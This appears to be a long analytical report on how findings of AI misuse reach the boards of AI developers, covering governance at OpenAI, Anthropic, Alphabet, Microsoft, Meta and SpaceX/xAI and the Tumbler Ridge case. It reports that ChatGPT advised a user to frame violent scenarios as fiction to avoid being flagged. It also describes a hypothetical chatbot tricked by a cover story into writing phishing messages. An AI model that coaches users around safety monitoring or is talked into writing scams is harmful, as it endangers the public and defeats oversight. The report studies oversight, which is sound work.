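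The committee's role in the reporting procedure is less clear, because the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention the committee. Risk Reports and updates on noncompliance go to the board, and the committee's two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, receive them as directors. The board may well ask them to study the reports first, since boards usually set up committees for that purpose. But the policy doesn't require management to send them anything more than the other directors get.

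OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a clearer role than Anthropic's committee, because a signed agreement confirms its power to halt a release and its chair's right to information. The phrase "helps oversee" suggests that Anthropic's committee mainly monitors and advises. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report, sometimes with the whole board and the LTBT.

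Sharma proposes a stronger role for board committees throughout the industry. If management bypassed a safeguard, it would have to tell the responsible committee promptly and present a plan to correct the problem. Anyone who overrode the rules without permission would face consequences. This would help directors find out when management had released a model without the promised protections, but not when a customer had defeated those protections, unless the rule also covered successful misuse.

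The trust may be able to learn about misuse informally through the committee. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment to the board gave directors chosen by the trust a majority. At least one of the committee's two members was therefore chosen by the trust, and the trustees could reasonably ask him how management was handling misuse. His duty of confidentiality to the company might limit what he could tell them.

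### The trust's votes and its information

The LTBT's power over board seats has grown. This power comes from a special class of shares called Class T. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported in 2023 that the trust chose one of five directors. The trust now chooses a majority.

The trustees can elect directors, but that doesn't automatically entitle them to the papers directors receive. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives them Risk Reports and regular briefings on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. A briefing on safeguards could include misuse, particularly if a trustee asked about it. When Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, it said that the trustees advise the board and management on critical decisions about the risks of AI. As advisers, they can ask for the facts behind a decision, although management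 may decide when to consult them.

These promises are easier to change than the trust's voting rights. The company's proposed charter establishes the trust's right to elect directors, whereas the board can change the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust, without its consent. If the board reduced the briefings, the trustees could threaten to replace the directors, but they would have less information to judge whether the directors deserved it.

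Some critics doubt that the trust could act against the company's wishes. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard this would be. He concluded that the company hadn't shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Other critics questioned the board's independence, since at one point it consisted of two executives, an investor and one other person.

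The prospectus has answered some of these questions. Anthropic has filed the trust agreement publicly, and Sharma describes who can enforce it in court. The trustees, the company and the co-founders have their own rights to do so. To sue, outside shareholders must have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting power for at least a year, and must keep that much throughout the lawsuit. Few investors could afford such a stake in a company with an expected value of $1.5 trillion, although several could combine their shares. An ordinary shareholder would therefore have little chance of forcing the trustees to act if they failed to use their powers.

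According to the prospectus, the seven co-founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Employees will hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay.

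Sharma notes that one of the seats the trust fills is subject to additional approval requirements. If the trust chooses four of the seven directors, as the reporting on the prospectus suggests, it can choose only three without anyone else's agreement, one short of a majority.

Mowshowitz also argues that the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported in October 2026 that the trustees included Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and the newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Trustees with these backgrounds may well be good at recognising when executives are hiding a problem, but they would probably depend on others to explain why a safeguard had failed.

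Anthropic staff have replied to criticism of the trust by describing it as a backstop that keeps the company committed to its mission, not a group that manages it from day to day. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects trustees to respond to individual hacking campaigns. Anthropic can also point out that, since Stein-Perlman wrote, the trust has appointed a majority of the directors, begun receiving the Risk Reports and gained the ability to request an outside review. The trust therefore has some power, even if others can overrule it in some circumstances.

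The trust's power to act on badly handled misuse might depend on the employees. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would need the employees' votes to overrule the trustees. Employees might refuse to give them those votes if they discovered that management had hidden a serious failure. But they might side with the founders if they thought the trustees had misunderstood a finding or were overreacting to it.

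## What the boards above Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI receive

OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides build and sell AI models, so a serious misuse finding matters to the whole company. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to much larger companies, Alphabet and SpaceX, while Microsoft and Meta develop AI alongside older businesses. The directors of Alphabet, SpaceX, Microsoft and Meta also oversee advertising, cloud computing, social networks or rockets, so AI misuse is only one of the risks they might hear about.

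### How size affects reporting

Anthropic considered the GTG-1002 case important enough to announce publicly. If DeepMind's staff caught a similar group using Gemini, Google's main AI model, to break into several companies, the case would compete for the attention of Alphabet's directors with privacy, competition law, child safety and the cost of new data centres.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) describes an annual company-wide risk assessment that helps directors see "critical risks". A company of Alphabet's size might never consider a hacking campaign with a few dozen victims critical.

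xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is also a fairly small part of its parent. According to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026), the unit containing xAI and the social network X had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. That is about a sixth of SpaceX's average quarterly revenue in 2025. But revenue is a poor guide to harm, because the victims of misuse are often outsiders whose losses never appear in the company's accounts.

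Large companies do have the advantage of internal audit departments and long experience of reporting to board committees. Listed companies must also publish who sits on each board committee and how often it meets.

### Alphabet and Google DeepMind

Alphabet's full board is ultimately responsible for overseeing AI risk. In October 2025 it set up a Risk and Compliance Committee to help oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those related to AI "as needed". The committee met once before the end of the year. Its three members also make up the Audit Committee, which met thirteen times in 2025.

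Management gives Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee "regular updates" on legal, regulatory and operational risks. The committee can ask for more information and investigate a matter with full access to the company's records and employees. A member who heard about a misuse case could therefore question DeepMind's investigators directly, but none of the committee's listed duties specifically requires management to report misuse.

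Several layers separate those investigators from the committee. In the board's public account of how Alphabet manages AI risk, AI governance teams work with specialists in privacy, security, and trust and safety. Senior management oversees emerging problems and includes AI reviews in the company's wider risk management. The account doesn't mention DeepMind's internal safety councils, and the board doesn't identify the executive who decides whether a particular case should go to directors.

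Alphabet also says that the internal committees overseeing its work on AI risk include members of Google's senior management and of the board. If an independent director sits on one of them, she might learn of misuse well before a formal report reached the board. But Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, is also a director, and he may be the only board member on these committees.

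### Microsoft

Microsoft assigns oversight of AI to a particular committee more clearly than Alphabet does. Its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee helps the board oversee policies, programmes and risks on "privacy, digital safety, and responsible artificial intelligence". The committee also covers environmental sustainability, competition law, trade and national security.

Most kinds of misuse would fall within that remit. Digital safety could cover fraud or abusive images, and a state-backed hacking campaign might also raise compliance questions about national security. But the committee could review Microsoft's policies against misuse without seeing any actual cases. The description of its remit doesn't specify how often it must hear about AI or which executive must report to it.

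Microsoft's extensive partnership with OpenAI creates a further difficulty, because Microsoft's directors might not hear about misuse that OpenAI's investigators discover, even if it also affects Microsoft's products. OpenAI would first have to tell Microsoft, and Microsoft's management would then have to decide whether to tell the directors.

### Meta

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) assigns generative AI to the board's Audit & Privacy Committee as part of "product compliance", along with cybersecurity, the well-being of young users and the integrity of Meta's platforms. Meta also has a Risk & Strategy Committee, but it isn't the main committee for AI misuse. Under the *Risk Strategy Committee Charter* (2025), it reviews strategic initiatives and advises the board on balancing growth against the company's exposure to risk.

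This arrangement dates from June 2025, when Meta disbanded its Audit & Risk Oversight Committee and its Privacy & Product Compliance Committee. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) gave the second committee principal responsibility for helping the board oversee AI development. That committee didn't also have to oversee the company's accounts, and it could investigate any matter within its remit with full access to Meta's records and personnel.

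The new committee has more duties than the old one. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee of the Board of Directors* (2025) lists seventeen, including oversight of the auditor, the accounts and tax policy. Only the twelfth mentions generative AI. The charter doesn't repeat the old committee's right of access to records and personnel, although members can hire their own advisers. The committee met five times between June and the end of 2025. It may have spent much of that time on AI, but we can't tell from the number of meetings.

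Meta's management must review the company's legal and regulatory compliance programme with the committee at least once a year. Like Anthropic's updates on noncompliance, this review could easily omit misuse by customers. Senior management also reports regularly to the board and its committees on "the most significant risks", which management itself identifies.

In his letter to shareholders, Robert Kimmitt, Meta's lead independent director, described the board's work on AI as covering talent, products, frontier models and infrastructure. He discussed abuse separately, as a problem on Meta's platforms. Misuse of Meta's AI could fall under either heading, so the managers responsible for AI and those responsible for platform abuse might each expect the other group to report it.

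The committee gets much more specific information about privacy. Meta runs its privacy programme under a 2020 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Each quarter, management must brief the committee on any material privacy risks discovered since the last meeting and on earlier ones that remain. An independent assessor also reports every quarter and meets the directors without management present. Only a majority vote of the committee can remove the assessor.

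A Meta board committee receives quarterly summaries of all privacy issues identified through whistleblower reports to the company's hotline, under settlement terms in *Exhibit A Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025).

The privacy reports might well cover a case in which someone used Meta's AI to steal users' personal data, but they probably wouldn't cover a scam that someone wrote with Meta's chatbot and sent by email. Meta could use the same system to report misuse, with a quarterly briefing on new and unresolved cases and an outside specialist who met directors alone. It already has the committee and the procedures, so this would probably mainly require more of the directors' time.

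### xAI and the Grok images

Elon Musk runs SpaceX and, according to its *S-1/A*, an amended share prospectus, can control the election of the whole board. SpaceX therefore planned to use the Nasdaq stock exchange's exemptions for "controlled" companies. The Council of Institutional Investors noted in a letter to SpaceX (CII, 2026) that these include exemptions from having a majority of independent directors and fully independent nominating and compensation committees. SpaceX can still appoint independent directors, but a director who challenged Musk over misuse would depend on him to keep their seat.

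In early 2026, people used Grok to make sexual images of women without their consent, and authorities investigated whether it had also produced child sexual abuse images. The directors could learn of this from the news, but they would have needed management to tell them how many images there were, why the safeguards hadn't stopped them and whether employees had raised concerns beforehand.

When the episode began, xAI's own directors were responsible for those questions. SpaceX's board took on the problem when SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. A SpaceX director might have learned about the images during the acquisition review, from later management reports, or only from the press.

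Musk said publicly that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star. His statement didn't cover images of adult women, or images that sexualised children without showing them naked. It also doesn't show what he or xAI's staff told other directors.

The prospectus is better evidence of what SpaceX's board knew. Reuters reported in April that SpaceX had warned in the prospectus that the investigations could hurt its access to markets. US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a filing, so most of them should have known about the investigations by the time SpaceX published it in May. By then the images had been in the news for months, and the filing doesn't show when the directors first heard about them or from whom.

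The filing also seems to discuss misuse more directly. Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, an unofficial repost of a press article, quotes a warning that "misuse" of SpaceX's AI products could lead to further regulatory penalties. In another quoted passage, SpaceX acknowledged that Grok's Spicy and Unhinged modes, which it designed to be less reserved than its standard products, carried heightened risks, including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

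If the quotations are accurate, the board had to consider both a failed safeguard and management's decision to offer modes that made this kind of misuse more likely. A director would want to know who approved the modes, what testing took place and whether anyone had predicted the images. A warning to investors doesn't give directors that information, because its purpose is to tell investors how the company might lose money.

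It is hard to tell from public information whether management kept the directors informed or they relied on the news. Investigators may find some answers. Authorities in Canada, Britain, Brazil, California and elsewhere still had inquiries open in April 2026. French prosecutors had summoned Musk that month to answer questions about several allegations, including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material, but he didn't comply. Class actions could also make internal messages or board papers public.

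### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders of listed companies can propose that the board change how it oversees AI. In 2026 the United Church of Canada's pension plan and other investors asked Alphabet to give its Audit Committee formal responsibility for AI risks that might affect human rights. They said Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters in October 2025, and that it was now unclear whether the board formally oversaw material AI risks. They cited Microsoft as a company that had assigned AI to a committee.

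Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, replying that all the directors regularly discussed AI strategy and that broadly worded charters let committees respond to new risks. This is a reasonable argument against confining AI to one committee, since AI affects almost everything Alphabet does. But directors could discuss AI strategy, including how much to invest and which products to launch, at every meeting without ever hearing about a case of misuse.

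The proposal received 3.73 per cent of the vote. Alphabet's founders hold most of the shares that carry ten votes each, so proposals that management opposes have little chance of passing. Even so, a proposal on the same ballot to give every share one vote received 31.10 per cent. Many outside shareholders were evidently willing to vote against management, but few did so over AI oversight.

A second Alphabet proposal asked the board to commission an outside assessment of how to reduce false information from the company's AI. It suggested using whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect the problem sooner, and received 9.26 per cent of the vote. In reply, the board cited the company's classifiers and more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which an internal team attacked Google's products, but it did not cite any misuse findings.

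The AI proposal that won the most support at Alphabet, with 12.21 per cent of the vote, concerned how the company obtains and uses data. It came from the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group that had already submitted a similar proposal to Microsoft, *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight* (2025). In May 2026, Meta's shareholders also voted on a proposal about AI data, and on another asking for a data protection assessment of its chatbots. Meta's board opposed both, saying that its Audit & Privacy Committee already oversaw these matters. Neither had much chance without the support of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and controlling shareholder.

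Alphabet and Meta each put ten shareholder proposals to a vote in 2026, and none specifically asked that directors receive reports of AI misuse. An earlier Meta proposal, published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023), came closer. It requested an independent review of whether the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee was effectively overseeing risks to "public well-being". According to the proposal, Meta had widened the committee's duties in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook users' data ended up in political campaigns. Meta disbanded the committee in 2025.

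### The four companies compared

| Company | Responsible body | Route to directors | Stated frequency | Explicit mention of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | The full board, with the Risk and Compliance Committee "as needed" | AI governance teams, then senior management | Annual company-wide risk assessment; "regular" updates to the committee | None in the committee's listed duties |
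| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Not given in the description of its remit | Not given in the description of its remit | No; the remit covers "digital safety" and responsible AI |
| Meta | Audit & Privacy Committee | Senior management and internal audit | Compliance review at least once a year; quarterly briefings for privacy only | No; the charter lists generative AI under product compliance |
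| SpaceX (xAI) | The board, which Musk can elect | Management under Musk; the steps below him are not established | Not established | Yes, as a risk to investors, in the prospectus as quoted by Askhoma |

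## How management filters what directors see

A misuse finding usually reaches directors only if several people in turn decide to pass it on. No developer has published the full route from an automated flag to a board paper, so the one described here is a reconstruction based on what companies have disclosed about individual steps and on ordinary corporate practice. Companies will combine or reorder some of the steps.

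### From flag to board paper

Suppose members of a gang tell a chatbot that they train bank staff to recognise scams. The cover story works, and the chatbot writes messages that trick bank customers into revealing their passwords.

A classifier makes the first selection by flagging conversations that score above a threshold chosen by staff. A low threshold would send reviewers too many harmless conversations, so staff accept that the classifier will miss some bad ones. If a gang uses twenty accounts and the classifier flags three, the other seventeen never reach reviewers, and nobody higher up can ask about them.

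An analyst then reads the flagged conversations and decides whether the user meant harm and broke the company's rules. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described this step for a case of suspected violence in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had to decide whether the user had violated OpenAI's policies and whether to refer the account to the police. Neither decision addresses whether directors should know about the case. An analyst with a long queue might ban the gang's three accounts and close the case without recording that a simple cover story got past the safeguards.

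If the analyst does record it, the head of the threat intelligence team decides whether to investigate further and tell management. She would probably consider how severe the harm is, whether the method is new and whether the gang has links to a known group. This gang used an old trick to steal a few hundred dollars from each of forty people, so the case may be reported only as part of a total, such as the number of accounts banned for fraud that quarter. Totals keep a report short and can show a trend, but they don't show how the gang succeeded. If thirty other gangs had used the same cover story, the shared weakness would matter far more than any single case, but the total wouldn't show it.

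Policy and legal staff decide whether the company must notify anyone and what employees may put in writing. Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting where staff wanted to alert the police more often than OpenAI's typical 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team argued for protecting users' privacy. The same concern could lead lawyers to remove names and quotations from an internal report, but they can do that and still keep the explanation of what went wrong.

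Lawyers concerned about future lawsuits may also restrict who gets a written analysis, or ask for a phone call instead of a memo. They do this to protect legal privilege, which lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. Directors can generally see the company's legal advice without endangering privilege, so it is a poor reason to keep a finding from them. But a frank account can't go in the directors' papers if it was never written.

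The executive in charge of safety then decides what the chief executive needs to know or decide, and summarises the quarter for him. That executive may have approved the safeguard that failed, and may be reluctant to report the mistake. In the summary, "we banned three accounts and don't know how many the gang has left" can become "we removed a fraud network". At OpenAI, the investigators and the legal department both report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to his statement in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). He therefore supervises both the people who make the findings and the people who review them for legal risk.

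Finally, the chief executive and the staff who organise board meetings choose what goes into the board paper. They may have an hour of the directors' time for all safety matters, and they reasonably favour those that need a decision or threaten the whole company. The directors therefore read only that fraud stayed within expected levels, with no separate mention of the gang. Each person along the way could defend their choice. But if management had assured the directors before launch that the model resisted such cover stories, the directors still wouldn't know that the assurance was wrong.

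### How the losses multiply

The classifier and the analyst determine whether there is a finding. The head of threat intelligence, the policy and legal reviewers, the executive who writes the summary and the people who prepare the board paper then each decide whether to pass it on.

If each of the four passes on 90 per cent of the important findings they receive, the board hears of 66 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each passes on 80 per cent, the board hears of only 41 per cent. For a company that made twenty important findings in a year, the directors would learn of about thirteen at the higher rate and eight at the lower. For them to hear of 90 per cent, each of the four would have to pass on more than 97 per cent.

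These probabilities are invented, and there are no public measurements to replace them. The calculation shows that a company can lose a third of its important findings without anyone being especially careless or secretive. Cutting the number of steps from four to two would raise the share from 41 to 64 per cent, even if nobody's judgement improved. A parallel route to the board would also help.

Real losses would vary from finding to finding. A spectacular attack by a foreign government would probably pass every step, if only because executives would expect directors to read about it in the news. A finding that showed an executive had ignored a warning might be much more likely than average to be dropped at several steps, for the same reason each time. The calculation also counts a finding as delivered even if its most important sentence was lost along the way.

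### Why a stricter board may hear less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira explained in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) why appointing tougher directors to counter filtering might backfire.

In one economic model, a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. He knows things about the business that the directors don't. If he tells them, they can give him better advice, but they can also monitor him more effectively and may stop him from doing what he wants. He therefore weighs the value of their advice against the risk of losing control when deciding what to tell them.

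The risk that a chief executive will withhold information from the board depends on who the directors are. Independent directors monitor more closely, so the chief executive has more to lose by informing them and may tell them less. A friendlier board, which is less inclined to intervene, may hear more and give better advice. Adams and Ferreira concluded that shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendly board than with a strict one. The argument applies only if the chief executive and the shareholders want different things, because otherwise the chief executive would have no reason to fear an informed board.

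By this reasoning, OpenAI's management is likely to be more open with the Safety and Security Committee before a release, when management needs the committee's approval, than afterwards, when misuse findings arrive. After the release, telling the committee more may mainly lead it to demand costly safeguards.

Elon Musk can control the election of SpaceX's directors, so he has little to fear from telling them about misuse of Grok. They might hear a good deal about it and still be unable to do much.

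The model leaves out much of what happens lower in the company, where an analyst may drop a case because it falls below a severity threshold, without considering how the directors would react. A chief executive also has reasons to tell even a strict board about a finding, since the directors might later learn of it from a newspaper and officers have a legal duty to report serious warning signs upward. Still, the model is a useful check on the assumption that a committee with more power automatically gets more information.

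### OpenAI's directors before and after November 2023

The best-documented complaint by an AI developer's directors about the information they received concerns safety procedures rather than misuse. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said his lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). The board gave no examples at the time.

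Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then left OpenAI's board, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2024), she also said that Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so they could hardly know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

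According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a second-hand account from DeepLearning.AI, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also reportedly didn't tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

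The two complaints describe different failures. If the report about the enhancements is right, the directors received a false assurance and would have had no reason to ask for more. In the India case, they heard nothing. In both cases, the problem arose between the chief executive and the board, so better reporting by junior staff to their managers would not have solved it.

OpenAI's reply relies on the independent review by the law firm WilmerHale. In a statement reproduced in Techyes' *Openai helen toner explains why sam altman was fired*, Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called the review extensive and said it had found that the directors had not fired Altman over the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. Taylor added that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman's return.

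This counters the popular theory that the directors had discovered a dangerous model, but it doesn't settle whether Toner's examples are true. Directors could lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he told them about safety procedures, even if they didn't believe any product was unsafe. The employees' support for Altman doesn't help much in judging her examples either, since most of them wouldn't have known what he told the board.

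Later sworn testimony supports the claim that the distrust went beyond Toner. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors while he was a director himself. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He hadn't sent it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

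Sutskever testified about his own accusations, and much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, rather than from his own observations. The memo also dealt largely with how Altman treated his executives. The testimony is therefore better evidence that senior people distrusted Altman than that any particular statement about safety was false. But it does show that the independent directors got a substantial part of their information from executives who bypassed the chief executive.

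### The Tumbler Ridge account

The second case clearly involves a user's violent conversations, but the public evidence does not show whether the independent directors were told about them. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

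The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gave the first detailed account of the decision. Over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged her posts. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of real violence to come and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders, whom the article didn't name, decided against it.

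OpenAI agrees with much of this. O'Leary confirmed in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had considered a referral. She wrote that they had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's threshold required. OpenAI also told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. In the letter, she didn't mention the disagreement among staff or say who made the final decision.

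The threshold for referral was therefore central, since staff could agree about what Van Rootselaar had written and still disagree about whether she meant it or whether an attack was imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence might never mention a target, method and time to ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred Van Rootselaar's account.

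Lawsuits by victims, their families and others make stronger claims about how far up the company the matter went. One complaint, reported by Michigan Public (2026) in April, alleged that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, but the company's leaders chose to deactivate the account instead. According to NPR, thirty new complaints in September alleged more specifically that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand.

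Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision. He also denied that the investigators report to Lehane or that public relations played any role. In his statement as NPR quoted it, he didn't say who made the decision or directly address the allegation about Altman.

Later that month the government of British Columbia filed its own suit. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's reporting, the suit alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. McIntyre (2026) reported for The Logic, in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, that the plaintiffs also say two of the employees who reviewed the account believed it showed a credible threat.

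It is fairly well established that the question went beyond the reviewers to people the Journal called leaders. Altman's involvement is an allegation that no court has tested. If it is true, one director knew, because Altman sits on the board, but he would have been acting as chief executive. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone told the Safety and Security Committee or the other directors before the shooting. Altman's public apology in April 2026 doesn't show when he first heard of the account.

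Directors might have had good reason to ask about the case in 2025, even if it was not their job to decide whether to call the police. Experienced staff had disagreed with their superiors about a possible threat to life, and the rule in dispute would apply to later cases. A board could have asked how often leaders rejected such recommendations and whether anyone outside the company had checked the threshold.

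Directors could not have learned about the second failure in this way. Van Rootselaar opened another account after the ban, and OpenAI says it found it only after the police released her name. Its system for detecting returning offenders had missed her. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report in Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised her on this account to present violent scenarios as fiction so that nobody would flag her again. If OpenAI is right about when it found the account, management did not know about it before the attack and could not have withheld it from directors.

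A referral might not have prevented the shooting. The Journal reports that police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. In court, OpenAI has pointed out that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that her daily use fell sharply from November 2025, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). These facts matter more to the company's liability than to whether directors should have known about the dispute, since in June 2025 nobody could tell how the case would end.

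The plaintiffs' complaints against OpenAI are unlikely to show what management told the board, because they contain the plaintiffs' allegations and Van Rootselaar's chats. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California rejected most of OpenAI's request for secrecy and ordered the complaints made public on 8 December. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she let OpenAI withhold only weapon-making instructions and one name.

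Internal messages would be more useful, but the plaintiffs may never obtain them if the judge grants OpenAI's request to dismiss all 41 suits. OpenAI argues, among other things, that it had no duty to warn the police. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to hand over information about its policies, its practices and its products' interactions with Van Rootselaar. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

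### When selection becomes suppression

Management has a strong case for filtering in general. Directors who read every misuse case would have no time left for the questions only they can answer. They would also be doing the executives' work, which would make it harder for them to judge that work independently. Someone has to choose which cases the board sees, and the people who investigate misuse every day are better qualified to do so than a part-time director.

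Early findings can also be wrong. If an investigator told the board about every suspected foreign spy, directors might press management to act before anyone had checked the evidence. Sending directors a user's private conversations would mean more people read them, often for no benefit.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that nobody examines the safety systems except "the same people who make money from it." He was arguing for outside regulation, but the same conflict of interest exists inside a company whenever the executives who choose which findings the board sees would also have to pay for the remedy.

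Selection and suppression differ mainly in the reason for leaving something out. An executive who omits a case because it repeats ten others or falls below a threshold the directors have approved is selecting. If he omits it because the directors might delay a product or question his earlier assurance, he is suppressing it. He may not see the difference, since a finding that embarrasses him can easily seem minor or not yet ready to share.

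Directors can rarely know an executive's motives, but they can check how he chooses which misuse cases to report to them. They could ask for his selection rule in writing and the number of cases it excluded, then have someone outside the reporting chain read a sample of those cases. The sample would show whether management had applied the rule in the same way to cases that reflected badly on it.

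To learn about cases like Van Rootselaar's, a board needs to know how often reviewers recommended a referral to the police and their superiors said no, as well as how many accounts were referred. The number of referrals alone would leave out that case, because OpenAI didn't refer it. OpenAI's leaders may have applied the referral threshold honestly in June 2025, and there is no public evidence that they hid the case from the directors.

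## How often and how fast findings reach directors

A misuse finding may reach directors too late for them to act on it, even if everyone in the chain passes it on. Routine reports and escalation triggers each catch some findings that the other misses.

### What each kind of report catches

Routine reports help directors notice problems that build up slowly. A director who reads about the same weak safeguard in three quarterly reports can ask why nobody has fixed it, even if no single case of misuse was serious. Because the reports arrive on a schedule, directors can also ask about misuse when nobody at the company thinks anything is wrong. But a hacking campaign can begin and end between two board meetings, so directors who rely on routine reports may learn of it only afterwards.

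An escalation rule can get news of a misuse campaign to directors within days if whoever wrote the rule foresaw that kind of case. It works badly for thirty small frauds with a common cause, because no single fraud triggers it. Directors who have heard nothing for four months also can't tell whether nothing happened or staff never applied the rule.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule for when misuse findings must go to directors. Anthropic's closest equivalent is its promise to tell the board promptly about serious breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but misuse by customers usually isn't a breach of that policy.

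### How long a finding waits

Suppose a board meets every quarter, or 91 days, and staff close the papers 14 days before each meeting. A finding made just before the papers close reaches directors 14 days later, but one made just afterwards misses that meeting and reaches them at the next, 105 days later. If findings are equally likely on any day, the average delay is about 60 days, made up of 45.5 days until the papers close and 14 more until the meeting.

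The same method works for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. Suppose each report covers evidence up to 30 days before publication and directors receive it the day it comes out.

| Route to directors | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly meeting, papers closed 14 days before | 14 days | About 60 days | 105 days |
| Risk Report every three months | 30 days | About 76 days | About 121 days |
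| Risk Report every six months | 30 days | About 121 days | About 212 days |

These figures are illustrative. They start from the day the developer concludes that misuse took place, which may be long after it began, and they assume that staff report the finding to the board at the first opportunity. Management might prefer to wait until the investigation is over. If that delayed every finding by one quarterly meeting, the average wait would rise from 60 days to about 151.

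Interim briefings shorten the wait. A monthly call with no papers to prepare would reduce the average wait to about 15 days and the longest to about a month. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise some "regular" contact between formal reports, so their directors may hear about findings much sooner than the table suggests, but neither company has published how often this contact happens.

Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 espionage campaign about seven weeks after the investigation ended. On the assumptions above, a finding made on the last day of the investigation would have had slightly less than a 40% chance of reaching directors in a quarterly paper before the announcement. Anthropic may well have told its directors at once, but it would have had to do so outside the quarterly papers.

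### When a regulator may hear before the board

Developers must report serious incidents to some authorities much faster than this. California's SB 53 requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires reports to an office in the state's financial regulator. Developers can also voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, they report to the European AI Office.

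| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Harm on a catastrophic scale; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
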